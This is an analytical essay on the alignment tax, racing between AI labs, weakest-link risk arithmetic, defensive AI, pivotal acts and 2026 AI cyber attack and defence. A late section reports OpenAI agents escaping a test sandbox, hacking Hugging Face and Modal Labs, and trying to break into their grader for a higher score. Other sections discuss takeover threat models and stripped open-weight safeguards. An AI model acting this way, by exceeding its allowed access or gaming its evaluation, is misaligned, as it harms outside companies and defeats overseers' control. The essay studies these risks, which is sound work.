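# Racing Dynamics and the Alignment Tax: Why One Safe AI Lab Does Not Remove the Risk from Others

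## What is the argument, and what ideas does it rest on?

In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, the alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building a system that reliably does what its developers and users intend, compared with building the most capable system without that assurance. Racing dynamics are the pressures on developers when each of them gains by arriving before the others. Together, these raise the worry that developers who put the most into safety may lose ground to those who put in the least. A simpler worry, which doesn't depend on competition, is that a company can make its own systems safe without changing the systems that other companies build.

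*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that fund safety work, defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. The intention need not be good, so a system that faithfully carries out a fraudster's plan counts as aligned. The researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrower notion, intent alignment, which means that the system is trying to do what people want it to do. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he distinguishes this from competence. A diagnostic system that misreads a scan while working toward the doctor's goal has failed in competence, and alignment research would not necessarily have helped. Both kinds of failure can hurt people, so "safe" below means somewhat more than "aligned".

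### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

The earliest use of *alignment tax* quoted in Wiktionary is from that same talk, which Christiano gave in San Francisco in 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, an essay on the concept, also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and says Christiano made the term popular. The term may be older, since Wiktionary's editors could have missed earlier uses.

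The meaning of "alignment tax" has shifted over time. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a page that Yudkowsky wrote in February 2017, "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", which was concerned with delay (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind). Christiano described a gap in ability between a system that robustly tries to help and one that is simply competent. By 2022, in a passage that Wiktionary quotes, Ouyang and colleagues were using the term for lost capability in trained language models. They wanted to avoid the tax because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models that perform better. A safety method might leave test scores unchanged but still delay a release by six months, and in a race that delay may matter more than lower scores would.

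LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* cautions that the word "tax" suggests money, but the tax can also take the form of developers' time, extra computing power or weaker performance. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system loses nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most people in the field expect something in between. Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers and governments can find the will to pay it, which may take an agreement that makes rivals pay too, or researchers can reduce it by finding aligned methods that sacrifice little compared with the alternatives.

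### The premises

Four premises carry the argument:

1. Harm from a powerful enough AI system can reach people outside the company that built it, including people who never chose to use it.
2. Alignment is a property of one system. Aligning one developer's system leaves every other developer's system as it was.
3. Several developers can build systems powerful enough to do such harm.
4. Care costs time, money or performance, so a developer who skips it can gain on one who does not.

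Premises 1 to 3 imply that one developer's safety is not enough to make the public safe if at least one of the others runs a real risk. This would be true even if the developers had never heard of each other. It would also be true if a safety technique had no alignment tax, because the technique would not reduce the risk from a careless developer until that developer adopted it. Premise 4 supports a second conclusion, that competition makes matters worse by giving each developer a reason to be less careful than it would be if it worked alone. Rejecting premise 4 therefore answers the worry about racing but does not affect the first conclusion.

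A recent incident bears on premise 1. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it fell on companies that had not built the agents, and no amount of care at Anthropic or Google would have prevented it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on others, so the party that causes it doesn't factor it into its decisions. Competition can reward safety when buyers bear the harm, as with child car seats, but it does so much less when the harm falls on strangers.

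Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a map of the field, puts alignment in one branch and coping with the effects of AI on the world in another. But the step from premise 2 to the conclusion assumes that an aligned system cannot shield people from an unaligned one. If defensive AI were strong enough, one good developer might protect everybody. Whether it could be that strong is a factual question about attack and defence, which the definition of alignment does not settle.

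Premise 3 fails if one developer has a long enough lead, because then only that developer's safety matters. But according to Axios, American labs and officials are currently worried that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are closing the gap and spreading advanced abilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

People dispute premise 4 the most. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* points out that safety is partly a capability, because a system that behaves badly enough is useless. It compares AI to cars, which were at first so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them useful. Further safety made the ride worse only later. If AI follows the same pattern, the tax could be zero or negative for years and then turn positive, perhaps just when the systems become dangerous. The essay also notes that a developer feels the threat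 of a faster rival before release but learns what a precaution was worth only afterwards, if ever. The premise alone does not establish how large the tax has been in practice, which requires measurement, or how much competition reduces care, which requires formal models and evidence.

### Adding up the risks

Some arithmetic shows how much the first conclusion can matter. The figures here are illustrations and estimate nothing. Suppose there are five developers. Four are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The fifth is careless and has a 15% chance. If the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that nobody fails is the product of the five chances of success, and the total risk is whatever remains:

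1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85) ≈ 18.3%

If one careful developer becomes perfectly safe, its 0.99 becomes 1 and the total risk falls by about 0.8 percentage points, to 17.5%. If the careless developer instead cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls by more than 13 points, to 4.9%. Even cutting the careless developer's risk from 15% to 14% lowers the total slightly more than making a careful developer perfectly safe.

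The combined risk also depends on the number of developers. Twenty developers with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 18.2%, almost the same as the original five, even though all twenty are careful.

Real failures would probably not be independent. Frontier developers use similar methods, hire from the same pool and read each other's papers, so if one misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. The table compares the independent case with two extremes. In the overlapping case, a single shared flaw causes all of the 1% risk at each careful developer and part of the 15% risk at the careless one. In the separate case, no two developers fail in the same period.

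| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures | Separate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers at 1%, one at 15% | 18.3% | 15% | 19% |
| One careful developer becomes perfectly safe | 17.5% | 15% | 18% |
| The careless developer comes down to 1% | 4.9% | 1% | 5% |

Overlap between the developers' flaws lowers the total risk, but it also removes the small benefit of a careful developer fixing only its own system, because the shared flaw can still make the other four fail. If the developer that found the flaw publishes the fix and everyone adopts it, the total drops from 15% to 14%. Shared safety research can therefore reduce risk that private fixes cannot, although the careless developer still poses a 14% risk.

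All of these calculations hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, but premise 4 is a reason to doubt that it would stay that way. Suppose one careful developer reaches perfect safety but becomes somewhat slower as a result, and another careful developer sees a chance to get ahead and lets its risk rise from 1% to 2%. If the risks are independent, the total goes back to about 18.4%, which cancels the whole gain from the first developer's improvement.

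### Weakest-link goods

Economists studied this structure long before anyone applied it to AI. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. Protection from a common disaster is a standard example. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked what happens when the amount of the good is not the sum of what people contribute. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* restates the answer using the example of a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, their total effort determines the city's protection. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best effort determines it. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch of a single wall, the smallest effort determines it, and the protection is called a weakest-link good.

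In Varian's model, each party chooses an effort x at a cost c per unit and receives a value v if the system holds. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance that the system holds by less than the one before, so each party has a stopping point beyond which more effort isn't worth its cost. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort among the others, so each party matches that effort up to its own stopping point. Many outcomes are then equilibria, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In the best equilibrium, every party's effort equals the stopping point of the party with the lowest value per unit of cost. Varian also notes that if costs differ between parties, adding parties makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with a high cost of effort.

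Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. A developer that values success at 100 stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to 1%. A developer that values success at only 6.67, perhaps because most of the damage would fall on strangers, stops at 15%. Because the system is only as safe as its weakest link, its chance of failure is also 15%. The effort that maximises the two developers' combined benefit would reduce this to about 1.9%, and the first developer would gain enough from the change to pay the second for its extra effort.

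The weakest-link structure also helpfully reduces the temptation to leave the work to others, because a party that slacks makes the outcome worse for everyone, including itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with participants who moved one after another. Theory predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and the results strongly confirmed this. Varian similarly finds that when one party moves first and the other can see its choice, the only equilibrium left is the best one.

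AI development differs from the model in two ways, with opposite effects. First, the combined-risk formula multiplies the developers' chances of success instead of taking the lowest, so extra care by developers who are already careful still reduces the risk. Economists call such cases weaker-link goods, and *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that self-enforcing arrangements for these goods can leave the parties better off than having no institution. Second, a builder who leaves his stretch of wall low only saves effort, whereas a developer that skimps on safety may also win customers, investment or a technological lead from more careful rivals. The experiments offered no such reward, so applying their encouraging result to a race would require further evidence.

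### The unilateralist's curse

Problems can arise even when no one is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom can start a project that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should, because the person who starts it will be the one who most overestimates its value. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item.

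Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a 10% chance of mistakenly judging a system safe when it is too dangerous to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. This risk arises even though no developer cuts corners to get ahead. The developers could reduce it by pooling their evidence or by discounting their own optimism, as sensible bidders lower their bids in case they have overvalued the item.

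Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the reasoning and asks where it matters. His example of the curse is geoengineering. Many countries could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, so the most optimistic country could decide for all. Yet he doubts this would happen, because states have long experience of negotiating over shared problems, and negotiation brings out what each side knows. Markets depend on people who back ideas that most others think worthless. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch dangerous drugs.

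History gives the critics some support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that past experience does not clearly support their principle of deferring to the group. The disagreement is largely about whether some safeguard, such as drug trials, can stop one party's decision from causing harm. Armstrong thought the curse was strongest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as a case of all three. He also noted the reverse problem, that too few good projects happen when any one party can block them. A rule that gave every developer or government a veto over AI releases would have this problem.

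### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The curse involves mistaken judgment, but in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of a race, the parties see their situation clearly and still end up worse off than they need to be. Two developers each choose whether to show restraint or race. The table shows the result for each developer, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
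|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. A promise to restrain does not help, because each would gain by breaking it. The developers need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

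An assurance game differs in one respect: each side likes mutual restraint better than racing ahead alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The developers don't need punishment once each can see that the other is holding back, so inspection and credible signals are more valuable than fines.

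The game that developers are playing depends partly on how much of the harm they count. Suppose that racing against a restrained rival would earn a developer $10 billion and raise the chance of a catastrophe by 14 percentage points. If the developer counts only the loss of its own $50 billion business, the expected loss is $7 billion and racing is profitable. If it counts $1 trillion of damage to everyone, the expected loss is $140 billion and it would rather match the rival's restraint. It might still race against a rival that was racing if it thought its own system would be less dangerous to have in front. In that case, it is playing an assurance game.

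In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories wrote that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", and Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. The petition fits an assurance game equally well, because in both games each developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and so has reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. The difference would show only after a developer's rivals had slowed down, when without enforcement it would keep to the slower pace in an assurance game but race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies may also differ in which choice they would make, and four developers who would gladly hold back together have little reason to start if they expect the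 fifth to race regardless.

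## Can a safe lab's models protect people from a dangerous model built elsewhere?

The argument so far has left out the possibility that a careful developer's systems could find the weaknesses a dangerous system would exploit and help people fix them in time. This would protect even people who had never used the developer's products, and its rivals' carelessness would matter much less. Whether it can work depends on how soon others get the same dangerous abilities and how much defenders can do before then.

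### How dangerous abilities spread

Other developers may develop similar capabilities on their own. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing, both in April 2026. If Anthropic had permanently withheld its model, OpenAI would still have had a system with similar skills that month.

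A developer can also publish its model's weights (its trained parameters). As AISI notes, open weights let organisations run a model without sending data to its maker, adapt it cheaply, and do safety research that requires access to the parameters. But the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, their safeguards posed little obstacle. The models were also cheap. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 and Opus cost $15.17.

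Even a developer that aligns a model well and then publishes its weights has no assurance that the versions other people make from it will be aligned, because a modified copy is a different system.

Even when a model's weights stay private, another developer can copy it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve its own Kimi K3. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off.

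The Decoder suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of it. If so, a careful developer's safeguards also limit what copies of its models can learn. But the evidence is circumstantial. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills, and the accusation of copying is unproven.

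Good security at a leading AI company protects the public as well as the company, because a thief who took a model's weights would immediately have its full abilities without the company's filters and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's stored weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building.

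### How much time the lag gives defenders

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose makers keep the weights private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

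*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, based on the research organisation Epoch AI's own index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), also from Epoch AI, found a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking in October, when Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models.

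| What was measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | Lee and Barry | 6–7 months |
| Hacking ability, models released up to June 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
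| Hacking ability, models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |

AISI's figures show the gap in hacking ability narrowing, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, so it's unclear whether the narrowing has continued. The two organisations used different tests, and the choice of test can change the estimate considerably. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

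Average scores can also hide how early an ability first appears. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. By late July, Kimi K3 had completed it too. It succeeded only once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but one success may be enough for an attacker who can make ten attempts.

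AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can look for weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose, for example, that defenders need three months to find and fix the important flaws in a widely used program, and its users need another two months to install the fixes. An eight-month lag would leave three months to spare, but a four-month lag would leave the last users exposed for a month.

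A developer can give defenders more time to prepare by sharing a model with them before its general release. If they get it two months early, the four-month lag gives them six months to prepare, which removes the shortfall. Frontier companies have tried this. A post on the programming blog jyn.dev credits two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, with using frontier models to find and fix flaws across the software industry before open-weight models caught up. An open-weight developer can also help, but perhaps only briefly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while chosen security partners evaluated it.

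None of these figures measures the lag between one closed developer and another. A careless company at the frontier may be only weeks behind a careful one, or ahead of it, and in either case defenders have no such window.

### The case for defence by aligned AI

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the optimistic view in its most general form. The name comes from an argument about the board game Hex, in which an extra piece never hurts a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player cannot have one. The assumption is that AI is similar, so people with aligned AI could match any strategy an unaligned system with similar resources might use to gain lasting influence. If they started with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence.

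On this view, aligned systems would contain a dangerous system built elsewhere, much as a large police force contains a criminal gang. Christiano offered the assumption as a rough approximation and discussed ways it could fail. The assumption requires aligned systems to be about as capable as unaligned ones, so a large alignment tax would undermine it. It could also fail because people need to protect their bodies, whereas an unaligned system might not care whether anyone survived.

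*Racing through a minefield* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where anyone's explosion can hurt everyone. Moving fast is dangerous, but so is letting reckless developers go first. One of Karnofsky's proposals for careful developers is "defensive deployment", in which a developer waits until its systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploys them urgently and widely to find security holes, watch for dangerous projects and leave later unsafe systems with less to exploit. He also proposes sharing safety research, warning others about dangers and monitoring AI projects worldwide, so his plan depends on cooperation from people outside the company, and probably from governments.

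Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that societies speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or democratic) acceleration. His examples include secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease and tools for checking information. Most of them would help against a dangerous AI system whoever built it, and they don't require anyone to trust a single company with the most powerful system. The approach appealed to Buterin largely for this second reason, because he worried about AI concentrating power almost as much as about AI escaping control. But somebody has to pay for these defences, and people who benefit from a public good are often tempted to let others pay for it.

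In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. Even the best available tools can be too weak, and Amodei evidently doesn't think defence is enough, since the same essay calls for laws that limit the pace of development. He also has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells such systems, so the claim needs independent evidence.

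### Why a large lead might not be enough

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out the pessimistic case in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He asked whether a careful group's powerful system, which stays under human control, could protect everyone if a less careful group later built one that escaped.

Byrnes was doubtful, partly because destruction can be much easier than protection. An attacker needs one disease or one route into the power grid, while defenders have to cover all of them. A controlled system would also have to wait for human approval, obey the law and avoid hurting bystanders, while an escaped one could steal money and computing power and ignore the damage. The people in charge of the controlled system might refuse to take drastic measures, even if nothing milder would work. Most companies would not break the law to prevent a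 predicted disaster, and most people would not want them to.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the first of these points. Suppose dangerous systems have a share *a* of the world's AI capability, and stopping each unit of attack takes *k* units of defence. If defenders put everything they have into the task, they succeed only when

1 − a ≥ k × a, which means a ≤ 1 / (1 + k).

When defence takes as much capability as attack (k = 1), defenders win as long as they have at least half of the total. If defence takes ten times as much, they win only if attackers have no more than about 9%. At a hundred times, that limit falls to about 1%. But defenders also use their AI systems for other things. If they devote only 1% of their capability to defence, attackers need just under 1% of the total to break through, even when k = 1.

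So Christiano's 99% might be plenty or far too little, depending on a ratio that probably varies by type of attack. Defenders can also lower this ratio, *k*, by repairing weak software in advance, roughly as Buterin proposed. However, the formula leaves out time and treats harm as something defenders can match unit by unit, even though stopping ninety-nine later attacks would not undo one that killed millions.

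### Pivotal acts

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that the first group to align a powerful system would have to use it for a pivotal act, something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example was a system that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He said he was not proposing this, but he expected any sufficient act to need about as much power. He thought that no system too weak to be dangerous could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

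The case for taking the idea of a pivotal act seriously is that a successful one would make the third premise of the argument false, since there would no longer be several developers able to do catastrophic harm. If defending against each attack is hopeless and governments will not act in time, it is hard to see what else a lone careful developer could do.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that expects to impose its will on everyone else gives rivals and governments good reason to distrust it, and perhaps to race against it or attack it first. Its plans also make cooperation on safety harder in the years before anyone has a system that could carry out the act. Critch thought developers could instead demonstrate the danger and get help from governments and other institutions, which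 have powers a company lacks. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is over whether those institutions would respond well enough, which Yudkowsky has little faith they would.

The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the developer most likely to attempt a pivotal act is the one that most overestimates how well it has aligned its system. A mistake at that moment could cause the disaster the act was supposed to prevent. Even a well-aligned system would leave its owners with enormous power over people who had never agreed to it. (States have more legal room than companies to disable foreign projects, but sabotage between states brings its own risk of war.)

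### Attack and defence in cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity is the best place to test these ideas, because attackers and defenders both already use capable AI. Anthropic reported that its Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in February 2026, more than all sources had reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. One company's closed model thus helped protect people who may never have used it, whatever system an attacker might use.

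For years Mozilla aimed only to make attacks on Firefox very expensive, because removing every flaw seemed unrealistic. But Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) The reasoning is plausible for a single program, which contains a finite number of flaws. Each flaw that Mozilla removes is gone for every attacker at once, so *k* in the formula falls as Mozilla removes more of them.

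Firefox also shows the limits of this protection. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested what GLM-5.3 could do with security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, not an attack on real users, but it shows that attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and may be able to exploit it before the update reaches users. Mozilla had long recognised a slower form of this problem. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update.

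Defenders also came under pressure outside the laboratory in October 2026, after a run of critical security disclosures. One, PHP2Shell, led to emergency patches for the web programming language PHP, and another involved the coding platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) traces the nickname "Black October" to these disclosures, which some people saw as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

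Lambert's best guess was that more people and resources were going into repairing the internet's software, and he took a report that emergency security teams were strained as a sign that the system was working. But teams would also be strained if they were starting to fall behind. He expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

Warnings about real attacks became firmer over the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks. He said that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in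 the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed lower costs for attackers largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Because of this resale, some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks are easy to detect, at least for now, so some of the reported rise could come from that,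 though the NCSC treats the increase as real.

In these reports, attackers gained speed and persistence against organisations that had left known weaknesses unrepaired, but not a new power that defenders cannot match. The reports therefore fit neither extreme view very well. A better model at a careful company may find more flaws, but it cannot make a small firm install last month's update. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI tools expose years of hidden flaws in quick succession and everyone has to update fast.

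The NCSC has set out a plan to automate more of cyber defence, with some AI agents looking for weaknesses and others detecting and containing intrusions in real time, according to Futurescot. But its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, warned in September that such systems were not yet mature enough to rely on and that AI would help attackers more in the short term. Attackers can use an unreliable agent against a thousand networks and lose nothing when it fails on most of them, whereas a hospital's defensive agent can harm patients by shutting down the wrong machine.

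### What the law lets defenders do

The law widens the difference between what attackers and defenders can do. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids accessing someone else's computer without permission, even to repair it, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar. An AI company that discovered a million vulnerable machines could warn their owners but could not lawfully fix the machines without their permission.

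Governments can sometimes do more. In 2021, after hackers broke into thousands of email servers running Microsoft software, a US court let the FBI remove malicious code from hundreds of them without asking the owners first. The FBI did not fix the underlying flaw or look for other intruders.

There are good reasons for such restrictions. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that tried to remove another worm called Blaster and install Microsoft's fix. It spread without permission and created so much traffic that it disrupted networks. An AI system with an equally helpful purpose could do more damage if it acted on far more machines. The law could give trusted defenders more freedom through warrants or prior consent from owners, but they would struggle to match the speed of an attacker who doesn't ask permission. This disadvantage is the practical form of Byrnes's worry about controlled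 systems, and it applies long before anyone considers a pivotal act.

OpenAI and Anthropic add their own restriction by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. This keeps those models from many attackers, but also from defenders who haven't registered.

### The attack on Hugging Face and Modal Labs

Several of these problems occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) called this a weeklong spree. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the agents had used one customer's testing environment and that the platform was not compromised, although early accounts had described Modal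 itself as hacked (*OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, Claims Journal, 2026).

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the behaviour was still alarming. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had given them, sacrificed individual members for the group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, with no calculation given, but the incident makes the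 general danger harder to dismiss.

The attack came from a leading American company during a test meant to measure danger, so Hugging Face did not have the months it usually takes open-weight models to catch up with closed ones to prepare. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable fact for anyone hoping to rely on defence. The attack also can't be blamed on one unusually bad developer, because Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta had reached real-world systems in security tests that same summer, mostly by basic means. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

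Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, according to The Decoder. It joined OpenAI's programme of trusted access for cyber defence only afterwards. AI therefore helped with the defence, but not through the kind of access that a plan based on one careful leader would rely on. Open-weight models can shorten the time before attackers gain an ability, but they can also help defenders who have no arrangement with a frontier company. A policy that restricted them would need to account for both effects.

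OpenAI tightened its testing environment, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios reported that he later suggested pacing AI development to give society time to "harden" around new abilities. His suggestion supports building defences, but it also implies that this takes longer than the current pace of development allows.

### Why biological threats may differ

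Results from cybersecurity may not apply to other dangers. AISI warns against using its measurements of the open-weight lag to draw conclusions about other abilities, and biology differs from software in ways that mostly seem to favour the attacker.

Protecting people from a new virus takes much longer than fixing software, where a company can copy one fix to millions of machines within days. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus behind Covid-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, nearly eleven months later. That was very fast by historical standards, but still longer than any of the lags in the table above. Manufacturers then needed many more months to produce enough doses for most of the world. An aligned AI system might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, make it and give it to billions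 of people.

Learning from experience is harder as well. Security teams see attacks constantly and improve their defences after each one, whereas a single engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone could learn from it. A disease also spreads by itself, so an attacker with very limited resources could cause disproportionate harm. This would be a very large *k* in the formula above.

Defenders also have some advantages in biology. An AI agent can attack a computer directly, but making a pathogen requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders and customers, which gives governments a point of control that has no close equivalent in software. Good ventilation, protective masks and sewage monitoring would help against many diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet. Buterin particularly emphasized such measures because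 they can be in place before an attack.

Refitting every school and hospital is slow, though, and a developer cannot speed it up by making its model more capable. Until that work is done, a careful company probably protects people from engineered disease more by helping to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of everyone's models, including those whose weights will soon be public, than by what its own models can do in an emergency.

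## What does it cost a developer to make a model safe?

Keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's answers takes staff time and computing power, and the filters sometimes block harmless questions. Most published measurements cover only one of these problems, so it helps to consider them separately.

| Part of the alignment tax | What to measure | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
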